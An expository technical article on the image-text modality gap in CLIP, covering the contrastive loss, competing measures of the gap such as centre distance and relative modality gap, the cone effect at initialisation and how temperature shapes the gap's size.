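# The image-text modality gap in CLIP: the distance between centres and its relation to downstream generalisation

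## CLIP, its training and how its generalisation is tested

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a model from OpenAI that turns images and texts into vectors in one shared space, so a photograph can be compared directly with a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them online. Training minimises a loss that falls when an image and its own caption become more similar. Even so, a picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" do not land in nearly the same spot, because images occupy one region of the space and texts another. A flat boundary is enough to separate the two regions.

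In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap (a modality is a kind of data, such as image or text). They found it in models that cover texts, natural images, videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

Researchers disagree on whether the modality gap matters. Liang and colleagues did not try to close it, because it was "not clear that it's desirable to have no modality gap". Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) regard the gap as a failure of the loss and propose a repair in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) challenge the common expectation that a smaller gap improves performance in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*. Part of this disagreement is substantive, but Sharma and Saxena (2026) argue in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* that part of it arises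 because people treat the gap as though it had the same effect on every task.

### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP consists of two neural networks that share no weights. The image encoder is a ResNet or a Vision Transformer, two standard designs for image recognition. The text encoder is a Transformer, the design behind large language models. Each encoder produces a vector, called an embedding, which CLIP rescales to length 1. All embeddings therefore lie on the surface of a sphere in hundreds of dimensions.

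For an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $y$, both of length 1, the cosine similarity is the dot product $x \cdot y$. It equals 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Since $\|x-y\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x\cdot y$, the caption with the highest cosine similarity to an image is also the nearest to it in Euclidean distance.

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ matched pairs, and $N$ was 32,768 for CLIP. Each image has one right caption in the batch and $N-1$ wrong ones. The contrastive loss, also known as InfoNCE, has an image-to-text half:

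$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{x_i\cdot y_k/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log p_{ii}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature. The fraction $p_{ij}$ turns the similarities between image $i$ and the $N$ captions into probabilities, and the image-to-text loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct caption. The text-to-image loss is calculated the same way, using the probability given to the correct image for each caption. CLIP's loss is the average of the two.

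A batch of three pairs, with invented similarities, illustrates this. The third photo shows a bicycle on a beach, so it partly fits the beach caption, which belongs to another photo.

| | "a dog" | "a beach" | "a bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| beach photo | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| bicycle photo | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

With $\tau = 0.01$, dividing by $\tau$ turns the dog photo's similarities into 30, 22 and 20. Exponentiation widens the gaps so much that the right caption gets a probability of 0.9996, so this row adds almost nothing to the loss. The bicycle photo's two highest similarities become 27 and 26, so the right caption gets only 0.73, and this row supplies nearly all of the image-to-text half. The columns give the text-to-image half. Its weakest match is the beach caption, whose own photo gets 0.88 and the bicycle photo most of the rest. The whole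 loss is about 0.07.

If $\tau = 1$ instead, every right answer gets a probability of only about a third, and the loss is 1.05, slightly below the 1.10 expected from blind guessing. The easy mismatches then contribute about as much as the near miss. At a low temperature the near misses dominate, and Mager and colleagues describe the resulting probabilities as winner-takes-all. CLIP learns its temperature during training, starting at 0.07 and ending at 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed.

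This loss does not depend on the overall level of the similarities. Adding 0.5 to all nine entries of the table leaves every probability unchanged. The matched pairs above have similarities of 0.27 to 0.30, which correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees, but the loss is still small at $\tau = 0.01$.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, make the same point with a drawing of three points per modality in a plane. As long as each point's true partner is also its nearest neighbour in the other modality, both the loss and its gradient can come close to zero, even when there is a gap. The loss is lowest when every image coincides with its caption, but many other arrangements come so close to that minimum that training has little left to correct. A low loss is therefore compatible with a gap. This doesn't explain why training ends up in an arrangement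 with a gap, because that outcome depends on the starting weights and the course of optimisation.

### Alignment and uniformity

Much of the literature describes embeddings by their alignment and uniformity, two properties that Wang and Isola (2020) defined in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. Alignment is how close matched items are, measured as the average of $\|x-y\|^{\alpha}$ over matched pairs. With $\alpha = 2$, this average is 1.43 for the three pairs in the table and would be 0 for perfect alignment.

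Uniformity is how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere. Wang and Isola measure it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\|u-v\|^2}\right], \quad t>0,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two embeddings drawn at random. Lower is more even, and a score of 0 means that all embeddings sit on one point. A simpler measure, such as the average dot product, would not do, because any set of embeddings with a mean of zero minimises it. Two tight clumps at opposite poles would count as perfectly spread.

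Wang and Isola proved that as the number of mismatched examples grows without limit, the contrastive loss splits into two terms. Perfect alignment minimises one, and perfect uniformity, if an encoder can achieve it, minimises the other. Their proof covers a single encoder that processes both members of a pair, typically two crops of the same image, and assumes that both come from the same distribution.

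CLIP breaks that assumption because its mismatched examples always come from the other modality. The loss pushes images away from the wrong captions, but no term directly pushes one image away from another. Mager and colleagues suspect that two separate encoders can partly separate images from wrong captions by drifting apart. Whether or not they are right, "uniform" needs a qualifier in CLIP, because images may spread evenly among themselves, and texts among themselves, while the pooled set still forms two separate clusters.

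### What each test measures

Generalisation means good performance on something that training did not cover. What that something is differs from test to test.

Zero-shot classification uses no labelled images from the task. The tester puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a {class}" and encodes it as a text embedding, called the class prototype. CLIP assigns an image to the class whose prototype is most similar to the image's embedding. Radford and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of several templates per class. They use "zero-shot" to mean generalisation to unseen datasets, which is weaker than generalisation to unseen categories. For example, CLIP may be tested on a new dataset of dog photographs after training on many other images of dogs.

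Accuracy depends on the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong class. Sato and colleagues base their analysis on this margin. Adding the same amount to an image's score for every class changes no predictions, even if it greatly changes the average similarity between images and texts.

Zero-shot scores also depend on the wording of the prompts. Chowers and colleagues note that changing the template can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6%. According to Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, CLIP's hand-written prompts were intensively tuned using all the classes in the test data. A difference of about a point between papers that use different prompts is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

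In retrieval, the query is an image and the candidates are captions, or the other way round. Recall at 1 (R@1) is the share of queries for which the top-ranked candidate is correct; recall at 5 and at 10 are the shares with a correct candidate anywhere in the first five or ten. The usual benchmark is MS-COCO, a set of photographs with five captions each. Retrieval tests generalisation to new images and to whole sentences instead of class names. The test is narrower when researchers first fine-tune the model on COCO's training images, as Mager and colleagues do, because the test images then come from the same source as the training images.

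Sharma and Saxena distinguish ordinary retrieval from mixed-modal retrieval, where images and texts are ranked in a single list. In ordinary retrieval, all the candidates belong to one modality, so a score bonus for texts raises every caption equally and doesn't change the ranking. In a mixed list, the same bonus can lift an irrelevant text above a relevant image.

Linear probing does not use the text encoder. The researcher freezes the image encoder, trains a linear classifier on its outputs with labelled images, and tests it on other images from the same dataset. This measures generalisation to new examples of known classes and, above all, what information the image features contain. For CLIP's Vision Transformers, Radford and colleagues took the features from before the final projection into the shared space. Those features do not share a space with any text embeddings, so we can learn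 little about the gap from such a probe's score. Mager and colleagues also use a linear probe, but they train it to tell image embeddings from text embeddings in order to detect the gap itself.

Few-shot adaptation falls between zero-shot use and full training, and gives the model a few labelled images per class, often 16. Radford and colleagues did this by fitting a logistic regression to the image features. Context Optimization (CoOp), an early prompt-learning method, keeps both encoders frozen and replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors. This changes the class prototypes but not the image embeddings. The basic test again uses new images of the same classes.

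That leaves open whether the adapted model still copes with classes it had no examples of. Zhou and colleagues designed the base-to-new test to find out. They split the classes of each of 11 datasets into two equal groups, train on 16 images per class from the base group, and test on base and new classes separately. With $B$ and $A$ for the base and new accuracies, the summary score is the harmonic mean

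$$H = \frac{2BA}{B+A},$$

which a low value on either side pulls down. CoOp raised average base accuracy from untrained CLIP's 69.34% to 82.69%, but its accuracy on new classes was 63.22%, against 74.22% for CLIP. An ordinary mean would put CoOp ahead by more than a point. The harmonic means are 71.66 and 71.70, a tie.

This test measures generalisation to unseen classes within a familiar dataset. The new classes are easier for CLIP, which scores almost five points higher on them than on the base classes without further training on either group. The drop from base to new classes therefore does not measure overfitting alone, and a comparison with CLIP without this further training on the same classes is more informative. Zhou and colleagues also tested prompts learned on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of mostly everyday objects, on the ten other datasets and on altered versions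 of ImageNet. Those tests measure generalisation to new datasets and to new kinds of image.

### Three questions about the gap

The claim that a smaller gap improves generalisation can mean at least three things.

To test whether models with a smaller gap perform better, researchers measure the gap in many pretrained models, usually as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and compare it with accuracy. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) includes such a comparison across models with encoders of different sizes. But these models also differ in many other ways. If larger models have both smaller gaps and higher accuracy, gap size and accuracy will correlate even if the gap has no effect on accuracy.

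To find out whether changing the gap in one model changes its performance, a researcher moves the trained model's embeddings and repeats the test. The weights and training data stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the move, though not necessarily from the smaller distance. Sharma and Saxena distinguish four operations that are all called gap removal: subtracting a fixed offset along one direction, deleting that direction from every embedding, deleting it and rescaling to length 1, and subtracting each modality's whole mean before rescaling. These operations discard different information, and a result for one doesn't apply to the others.

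Training CLIP for a smaller gap requires a new loss or an extra round of training. Among the methods that Sato and colleagues compare, CLIPRefine trains CLIP further after pretraining, while AlignCLIP includes this goal in pretraining. Both change the whole arrangement of embeddings along with the gap, so a better score shows that the method works, but not that the smaller gap caused the improvement. Showing that requires a control with the same data and the same amount of training, but without the part that closes the gap.

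The answers can differ without contradiction. For example, training with a new loss might shrink the gap and raise accuracy, while shifting the old model's embeddings might shrink the gap just as much without raising accuracy.

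## The distance between the image centre and the text centre

The usual measure of the modality gap replaces each cluster of embeddings with a single point, its average, and takes the straight-line distance between the two points. Liang and colleagues introduced it. Given $N$ image embeddings $x_i$ and $N$ text embeddings $y_i$, all of length 1, the gap vector is the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding:

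$$\Delta = \bar{x} - \bar{y}, \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{x_1+\dots+x_N}{N}, \quad \bar{y} = \frac{y_1+\dots+y_N}{N}$$

Its length, $\|\Delta\|$, is the centre distance. Liang and colleagues computed it for CLIP on 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO and got 0.82.

The centre distance lies between 0 and 2. An average of vectors of length 1 cannot be longer than 1, so both centres lie inside or on a sphere of diameter 2. The distance is 2 only if all the images are at one point on the sphere and all the texts are at the opposite point. It is 0 whenever the two averages coincide, which can happen even if the images and texts are distributed very differently.

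Expanding the square shows what moves the number:

$$\|\Delta\|^2 = \|\bar{x}\|^2 + \|\bar{y}\|^2 - 2\,\bar{x}\cdot\bar{y}$$

The squared distance between the centres is $\|\bar{x}-\bar{y}\|^2 = \|\bar{x}\|^2 + \|\bar{y}\|^2 - 2\,\bar{x}\cdot\bar{y}$. The first term is the average cosine similarity between two images (counting each image with itself), the second is the same for texts, and $\bar{x}\cdot\bar{y}$ is the average similarity between an image and a text, matched or not. So the distance can shrink because images and texts become more similar to each other, or because the members of each modality become less similar to one another, since a modality spread evenly over the whole sphere has its centre at the origin.

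### Squares, signs and names

Published figures for the modality gap use different scales. Sato and colleagues define the gap as $\|\Delta\|^2$, which runs from 0 to 4. On their scale, CLIP's centre distance of 0.82 would be 0.67. Squaring also makes reductions look larger, since halving the centre distance reduces its square by three quarters.

The gap values in *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) are harder to convert. The paper writes its formula with a square but gives the range as 0 to 2, which fits only the unsquared distance. The reported gap of 0.66 could therefore mean a centre distance of 0.66 or, if the distance was squared, 0.81. Liang and colleagues make a related slip when they call $2(1 - x\cdot y)$ the Euclidean distance between two embeddings. It is the squared distance, although their formula for the gap itself has no square.

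Chowers and colleagues subtract in the other order, text minus image. The resulting vector has the same length but the opposite sign, so using one paper's shift with the other's formula will widen the gap instead of closing it.

Some papers use "modality gap" for a different quantity. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Compromise*, define the "standard modality gap" as 1 minus the average cosine similarity of matched pairs. This quantity, which they call the Raw Gap, equals half the mean squared distance between an image and its own caption. They call the distance between centres the Centroid Gap. For CLIP they report a Raw Gap of 0.733 and a Centroid Gap of 0.686, close enough for a reader to mistake one for the other.

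### From the centres to the matched pairs

An exact identity connects the centre distance to the distances of the matched pairs. Let $d_i = x_i - y_i$ be the difference between an image and its caption. Chowers and colleagues call this the local gap, and the average of the local gaps is the gap vector $\Delta$. Write each difference as $d_i = \Delta + (d_i - \Delta)$ and expand its squared length:

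$$\|d_i\|^2 = \|\Delta\|^2 + 2\,\Delta\cdot(d_i - \Delta) + \|d_i - \Delta\|^2$$

Now average over all pairs. The deviations $d_i - \Delta$ sum to zero, so the middle term disappears:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i - y_i\|^2 = \|\Delta\|^2 + V, \qquad V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|d_i - \Delta\|^2$$

The mean squared distance between an image and its matched caption equals the squared distance between the centres plus the variance of the pair differences. Since the variance cannot be negative, the centre distance is a lower bound on the root-mean-square pair distance. The two are equal only when the same vector separates every image from its caption.

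The bound means that a large centre distance guarantees that matched pairs are far apart on average, but a small one does not guarantee that they are close. Liu and colleagues report a Raw Gap of 0.733, which corresponds to a mean squared pair distance of 1.47, and a Centroid Gap of 0.686, whose square is 0.47. If both figures come from the same embeddings, the offset between the centres accounts for about a third of the mean squared pair distance, and variation from pair to pair accounts for the rest.

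Two examples on the unit circle show how much the centre distance can differ from the pair distance. In the first, two images sit at −20° and 20° and their captions at 40° and 80°, so each caption is its image rotated by 60° and lies exactly 1.0 from it. The image and text centres are each 0.94 from the origin and 60° apart, so the centre distance is 0.94, a good approximation of the pair distance.

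In the second example, the images stay at −20° and 20°, and each caption is placed at the other image's position. Both modalities now have the same centre, so the centre distance is 0, the lowest possible value. However, each image is still 0.68 from its own caption, and its nearest caption is the wrong one.

Images and captions can also match correctly when their centres are far apart. Suppose three images lie on a globe at latitude 30° north, evenly spaced in longitude, and their captions lie at the same longitudes at 30° south. The centre distance is 1.0, larger than in either circle, yet every image's nearest caption is its own. The offset between the centres doesn't affect the ranking because it runs north to south, while the differences in meaning run east to west.

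### Four objections

In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) raise four objections of unequal strength to the centre distance, which they call L2M (the L2 distance between means).

One objection is that the centre distance doesn't account for how widely a model's embeddings are spread over the sphere. The contrastive loss depends only on relative similarities, so one model may spread its embeddings widely and another pack them into a small region, and a distance of 0.8 means something different in each. In the globe example, if all three images and their captions move to a single longitude, the centre distance is still 1.0, but each modality has shrunk to a point and the images can no longer be told apart. Two models with equal centre distances can differ in spread only up to a limit, because a widely spread modality has a centre near the origin. Within that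 limit the objection holds, and it matters most when comparing different models.

The centre distance also does not depend on which caption belongs to which image. Schrodi and colleagues imagine two distributions that occupy the same region but are rotated against each other. As with swapped captions, the distance does not reflect the mismatch between pairs, so it cannot be read as a measure of alignment. But for the same reason, as Chowers and colleagues point out, it can be used where no pairing exists, for example with a set of photographs and an unrelated set of sentences.

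They also object that a few outlying dimensions can dominate the distance. The squared centre distance is the sum of the squared differences between the image and text means in each dimension. Schrodi and colleagues found that most dimensions of CLIP's embeddings have nearly the same mean for images and texts, but a few differ greatly, and two of these are enough to separate the modalities perfectly. In a hypothetical example where the means differ by 0.5 in two dimensions and by 0.01 in the other 510, the two dimensions account for 91% of the squared distance.

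The distance between centres does not show how many dimensions share the gap, but it is not clear that this is a fault. Rotating the image and text embeddings together leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. One such rotation aligns the gap vector with a single axis, so that one dimension carries the entire gap. Rotation can therefore change the number of dimensions that share the gap without changing the distance between centres.

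The last objection is that straight-line distance is unintuitive for points on a sphere. This matters little for two embeddings, because the straight-line distance between them always grows with the angle, but slightly more for the centres, which usually lie inside the sphere and so can't be joined by an arc along its surface.

### The relative modality gap

Schrodi and colleagues propose the relative modality gap (RMG) as a remedy. It starts from a cosine distance scaled to run from 0 to 1, $d(u,v) = (1 - u\cdot v)/2$. Let $P$ be the average distance of matched pairs and $W$ the average distance between two different embeddings of the same modality:

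$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} d(x_i, y_i), \qquad W = \frac{1}{2N(N-1)}\Big[\sum_{i\neq j} d(x_i, x_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} d(y_i, y_j)\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{RMG} = \frac{P}{W + P}$$

The value is 0 when every image coincides with its caption, and 1 when all images are at one point and all captions are at another. Above 0.5, an image is on average further from its own caption than two random items of the same modality are from each other.

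RMG answers the first two objections. It divides by the spread, so the wide globe has an RMG of 0.31 and the collapsed one has an RMG of 1, although their centre distances are equal. Because $P$ uses matched pairs, swapping the captions no longer produces a score of 0.

Switching to cosine similarity does not solve the problems of outlying dimensions and straight-line distance, although Schrodi and colleagues say it does. For vectors of length 1, $d(u,v)$ is exactly a quarter of the squared straight-line distance, so the same few dimensions dominate it in the same proportion, and it does not measure arc length. The pair-distance identity gives $P = (\|\Delta\|^2 + V)/4$, so RMG still includes the centre distance, mixed with the variance of the pair differences.

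Because RMG is a single ratio, it cannot separate an offset between the centres from bad pairing. The swapped captions on the circle have an RMG of 0.50, with no offset and every match wrong. If the images on the globe move to about 41° north and their captions to 41° south, RMG is also 0.50, but the centre distance is 1.31 and every match is right. RMG can also fall either because pairs moved closer or because the embeddings spread out, and the ratio alone cannot distinguish the two.

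### Linear separability

Another measure is how easily a classifier can tell the modalities apart. Fahim and colleagues train a linear classifier on 80% of the embeddings to label each one "image" or "text", then test it on the remaining 20%. They credit this measure to earlier work by Michael Welle. An accuracy of 100% means a flat boundary completely divides the two clusters. With equal numbers of images and texts, 50% means they are fully mixed.

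Two clusters of embeddings can be completely linearly separable even when their centres are close together. Fahim and colleagues built a version of CLIP that should not have developed a gap. They replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders identical images, and shifted the second encoder's output so that the two clusters overlapped at the start. They then trained on 2,048 COCO images until the loss reached zero. The centre distance rose from 0.00 to only 0.06 (or 0.24, if the reported figures are squared distances), while linear separability rose from 50% to 100%.

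A linear classifier can separate image and text embeddings perfectly even when their centres are close. It needs only one direction in which the distance between the clusters exceeds their thickness. Their width in other directions doesn't matter, just as two sheets of paper lying a millimetre apart are separable however wide they are. A small centre distance therefore doesn't mean that the modalities have mixed. Classification accuracy is a poor measure for comparing ordinary CLIP models, because once it reaches 100%, it is the same for a gap of 0.06 as for one of 0.8. It is more useful for checking whether a method intended to close the gap has done so.

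Fahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three versions of CLIP on COCO with 128-dimensional embeddings, one with the ordinary loss and two with extra terms for alignment and uniformity. All three measures are available for these models:

| Loss used in fine-tuning | Centre distance as reported | Linear separability | Mean squared pair distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP loss | 0.66 | 100% | 0.82 |
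| With alignment and uniformity within each modality | 0.08 | 73% | 0.54 |
| With uniformity across modalities as well | 0.14 | 83% | 0.69 |

The measures rank the models in the same order but differ in the size of the change. Between the first row and the second, the reported centre distance falls by almost nine tenths, while the mean squared pair distance falls by only a third. The identity explains this difference by a rise in $V$, from 0.38 to 0.53 if the reported distances are unsquared, or from 0.16 to 0.46 if they are squared. Either way, the centres moved closer together while the individual pair differences became more varied. The second row also compares oddly with the experiment on identical images, where separability was perfect at a smaller centre distance.

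Tschannen, Mustafa and Houlsby (2022) report a similar case in *CLIPPO*, where they trained a single Vision Transformer to process both photographs and text drawn as an image. When they added pairs of consecutive sentences to the training data, the visible clustering disappeared and the centre distance dropped sharply. But even where the centre distance was below 0.1, matched images and texts remained more than 0.5 apart on average. By the identity, the offset then accounts for less than 4% of the mean squared pair distance. The rest is specific to each pair, so shifting the whole cluster could not remove it.

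### Measures that split the gap

Two more recent proposals try to separate the offset from other differences between image and caption embeddings. Liu and colleagues pair their Centroid Gap with a Distribution Gap, which is the average cosine distance between matched pairs after full centring. Full centring subtracts from each embedding the mean of its own modality and rescales the result to length 1. The Distribution Gap is 0 if images and captions differ only by an offset, 1 if the pairing is no better than random, and 2 if each centred caption embedding points in the opposite direction to its matching image embedding.

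Liu and colleagues report that full centring cut CLIP's Centroid Gap from 0.686 to 0.020 but left the Distribution Gap at 0.685, and they present this as evidence that such corrections are superficial. However, the definition of the Distribution Gap already includes full centring, so centring the embeddings beforehand could hardly change it. The measure is still useful, and they find that it tracks captioning quality across versions of their own method more closely than the Raw Gap does.

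Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025), in *Fill the Gap*, use a Fréchet distance, borrowed from the evaluation of image generators. With $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_y$ for the covariance matrices of the two modalities, its square is

$$F^2 = \|\Delta\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_x + \Sigma_y - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_x\Sigma_y}\big)$$

The second term is 0 when both clusters have the same shape and orientation. Role and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each modality follows a multivariate normal distribution, which embeddings on a sphere do not. Even without that assumption, the trace term is the smallest value that $V$ could take for any pairing of two clusters with those covariances, so $F$ always lies between the centre distance and the root-mean-square pair distance. $F$ does not use the actual pairing, so it is 0 for the swapped captions, as is the centre distance.

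They also directly measure how the gap affects retrieval. They put images and captions into one pool, search it with an image, and record the rank of the first caption. With CLIP and 2,500 COCO pairs, that rank was 2,474 on average, so nearly all the other images came before any caption. When they searched with a caption, the first image appeared at rank 732 on average. The distance between the two centres would not have shown this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

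Applied to the three small arrangements, the measures give these results:

| Arrangement | Centre distance | Pair distance | Linear separability | RMG | Distribution Gap | Correct nearest captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, captions turned by 60° | 0.94 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.50 | half |
| Circle, captions swapped | 0 | 0.68 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 | none |
| Globe, 30° north and south | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.31 | 0 | all |

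Only the Distribution Gap ranks the arrangements in the order of their correct matches. But it would be the wrong measure for a search over images and captions together. If the images on the globe sit at 60° north and their captions at 60° south, the Distribution Gap is still 0 and every search among captions alone still succeeds. But each image is now 1.73 from its own caption and only 0.87 from the other images, so a mixed search ranks the other images above the correct caption. This failure depends on the size of the offset relative to the spread, which the Distribution Gap excludes by design.

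### The gap depends on the data

These distances depend on the images and texts used to measure them as well as on the model. Tschannen and colleagues found somewhat larger centre distances on COCO than on WebLI, the web data they used for training, with the same models. They suggest that COCO's captions, which people wrote for the dataset, differ in distribution from the text that accompanies images online. The choice of data can also reverse a comparison. Raising the share of sentence pairs in training from 25% to 50% increased the centre distance on COCO, although introducing such pairs had reduced it.

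The centre distance changes most when class names replace captions. Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with alignment and uniformity terms in the loss, and they report a centre distance of 0.08 on COCO. On five image-classification datasets, with class prototypes in place of captions, the same kind of model averages 0.53, against 0.71 for the version with the ordinary loss. Fine-tuning on COCO nearly closed the gap on COCO but reduced it by only a quarter for classification. A study that relates the gap to zero-shot accuracy therefore needs to measure it on the classification task's own images and prototypes.

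## How large the gap is and what sets its size

The base and large versions of OpenAI's CLIP both have a centre distance of 0.82 on COCO. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements for several related models on the same dataset. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and the two versions in the table were trained on the DataComp dataset. SigLIP's loss classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. SLIP adds a term to CLIP's loss that draws together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same image. B and L stand for base and large Vision Transformers.

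| Model | Evaluation data | Centre distance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5,000 COCO pairs | 0.82 | Liang and colleagues |
| CLIP B/32 and L/14 | COCO | 0.82 and 0.82 | Mistretta and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP B/32 and L/14 | COCO | 0.82 and 0.80 | Mistretta and colleagues |
| SigLIP B/16 | COCO | 1.05 | Mistretta and colleagues |
| SLIP B/16 and L/16 | COCO | 0.57 and 0.49 | Mistretta and colleagues |
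| CLIP B/32, fine-tuned at temperature 1 | COCO | 0.007 | Mistretta and colleagues |
| CLIP B/32, fine-tuned at temperature 0.01 | COCO | 0.88 | Mistretta and colleagues |

SigLIP's loss includes a learned bias that can cancel any constant added to all the similarities, so a gap can persist without raising the loss, as it can in CLIP. This does not explain why SigLIP's gap is the largest. Mistretta and colleagues attribute SLIP's smaller gap to the extra image term in its loss, but SLIP is a separately trained model, so the comparison doesn't isolate that term's effect.

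Liang and colleagues report that CLIP embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between two COCO images and 0.51 between two captions. If these are the same embeddings whose centres lie 0.82 apart, the average similarity between an image and a caption must be about 0.15. This corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, compared with roughly 60 degrees between two images or two captions.

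The distances in the table apply only to COCO, and even the ranking of two models can change with the evaluation dataset. Schrodi and colleagues compared two models trained on different amounts of unfiltered web data. The model trained on less data has the larger gap on COCO (0.898 against 0.875) but the smaller one on ImageNet (0.947 against 0.961), where class names replace captions.

The training recipe also affects the gap. Liang and colleagues trained four models on the roughly three million image-text pairs of Conceptual Captions, with embeddings of 64, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions. The gap ended between 0.34 and 0.35 in all four, so the number of dimensions hardly matters, but this is less than half of CLIP's gap. Training from scratch on COCO gave a gap of 1.30 in an experiment by Liang and colleagues and 0.29 in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal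 Learning* (Yaras, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The temperature was 0.01 in the first experiment and learned in the second, but the two were not designed as a comparison.

### One direction carries the offset

Sharma and Saxena tested whether the difference between the image and text means lies along the main axis of the data. They pooled image and text embeddings and used half of the data to find the leading principal direction, the axis along which the pooled embeddings vary most. On the other half, they measured the share of the squared distance between centres that lies along this axis. The share was 94.4 to 99.9% across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset.

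Position along this axis separates images from texts without error. The second principal direction separates them poorly, and random directions do no better than chance on average. The axis hardly changed between the two halves of the data, and it met the stability criterion in 62 of 63 comparisons between datasets. The direction of the gap therefore depends much less on the data than its size does.

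The high share is expected with a gap as large as CLIP's. With equal numbers of images and texts, the offset adds a quarter of the squared centre distance, or 0.17 for CLIP, to the variance along its axis. The total variance within a modality is 1 minus the average similarity, or about 0.51, spread over hundreds of dimensions. Another axis would need about a third of that total to have the largest variance.

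Schrodi and colleagues found that two dimensions are enough to separate the modalities. These are the dimensions with the largest mean in each modality. They separate images from texts on both ImageNet and COCO, and each varies widely within one modality and hardly at all within the other.

This is consistent with the finding that the gap lies along a single direction, because a vector can have most of its length on a few coordinate axes. Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change CLIP's loss, so this concentration must come from the encoders or the optimiser.

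The modalities differ in more than their offset. Sharma and Saxena removed the offset by full centring and still found a separation between image and text embeddings in 21 of the 23 combinations.

### Untrained encoders start apart

A gap exists before training begins. Liang and colleagues passed COCO images through a ResNet with random weights and found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the embeddings of different images. The averages were 0.72 for an untrained Vision Transformer and 0.67 for an untrained text Transformer. They call this the cone effect because each encoder's embeddings point into a narrow cone. Random noise inputs also produced cones, so the effect doesn't depend on real data.

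The main cause of the cone effect is the non-linear step in each layer. A common choice, the ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, so no two outputs can point in opposing directions. In a wide layer with random weights and no biases, two inputs at right angles come out with a cosine similarity of 0.32. A second layer raises it to 0.49 and a third to 0.60. Random biases, which both inputs share, raise it further. When Liang and colleagues removed the non-linear step from their test networks, little of the effect remained.

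They also proved a general version for a random layer with biases and a ReLU. If one input vector is $r$ times as long as the other and their cosine similarity is below $2/(r+1/r)$, the probability that the layer increases their similarity approaches 1 as the layer gets wider. For vectors of equal length, this condition holds for every pair that doesn't already point in the same direction.

The position of the cone depends on the random initial weights. Liang and colleagues initialised the same network 25 times, gave each copy the same data and got 25 distinct clusters. Two separately initialised encoders would therefore place their embeddings in different regions before training, even if both processed the same images.

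Two versions of CLIP were trained from scratch on COCO to test how much of this initial gap survives. In the ordinary version, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, rotating the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training cut the starting gap to 0.04, but training then opened a gap of 0.75. Each figure is an average over three runs.

Training can evidently create a gap by itself, but the final gap still differed by 0.55 depending on the starting point. The runs were small, with batches of 64 pairs. If OpenAI's CLIP also started near 1.19, its much longer training narrowed the gap to 0.82.

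### Low temperatures and mismatched pairs

Liang and colleagues measured how CLIP's loss varies with the gap by moving its image and text embeddings towards each other in steps, rescaling them to length 1 and recalculating the loss each time. At CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures this rise faded, and closing the gap lowered the loss.

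This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training had already brought CLIP close to a minimum of its loss at that temperature. Almost any displacement should therefore raise the loss, whether or not a gap is useful in general.

Further training is a better test. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO at six temperatures between 0.01 and 1, and higher temperatures produced smaller final gaps. Mistretta and colleagues repeated the two extremes for 30,000 steps each, updating only the final projection layers. The final gap was 0.88 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.007 at a temperature of 1. Only the temperature differed between the two runs, so it must have caused the difference.

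The effect of temperature depends on mismatched pairs, in which the image is closer to another caption than to its own. In a simulation, Liang and colleagues placed six images on the equator of a globe, 15° apart. They put the six captions at the same longitudes, swapped two of them, and moved the captions as a group towards or away from the equator. A barrier to closing the gap appeared at low temperature, but it disappeared when they put the swapped captions back.

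This happens because moving the captions to latitude $\theta$ multiplies every similarity by $\cos\theta$, so at 60° all the differences between similarities are half as large. The table shows the effect on the loss in a simplified case where each image has only two candidates, its own caption and another 15° away.

| | Temperature 0.01, no gap | Temperature 0.01, captions at 60° | Temperature 1, no gap | Temperature 1, captions at 60° |
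|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a correctly placed pair | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.676 | 0.685 |
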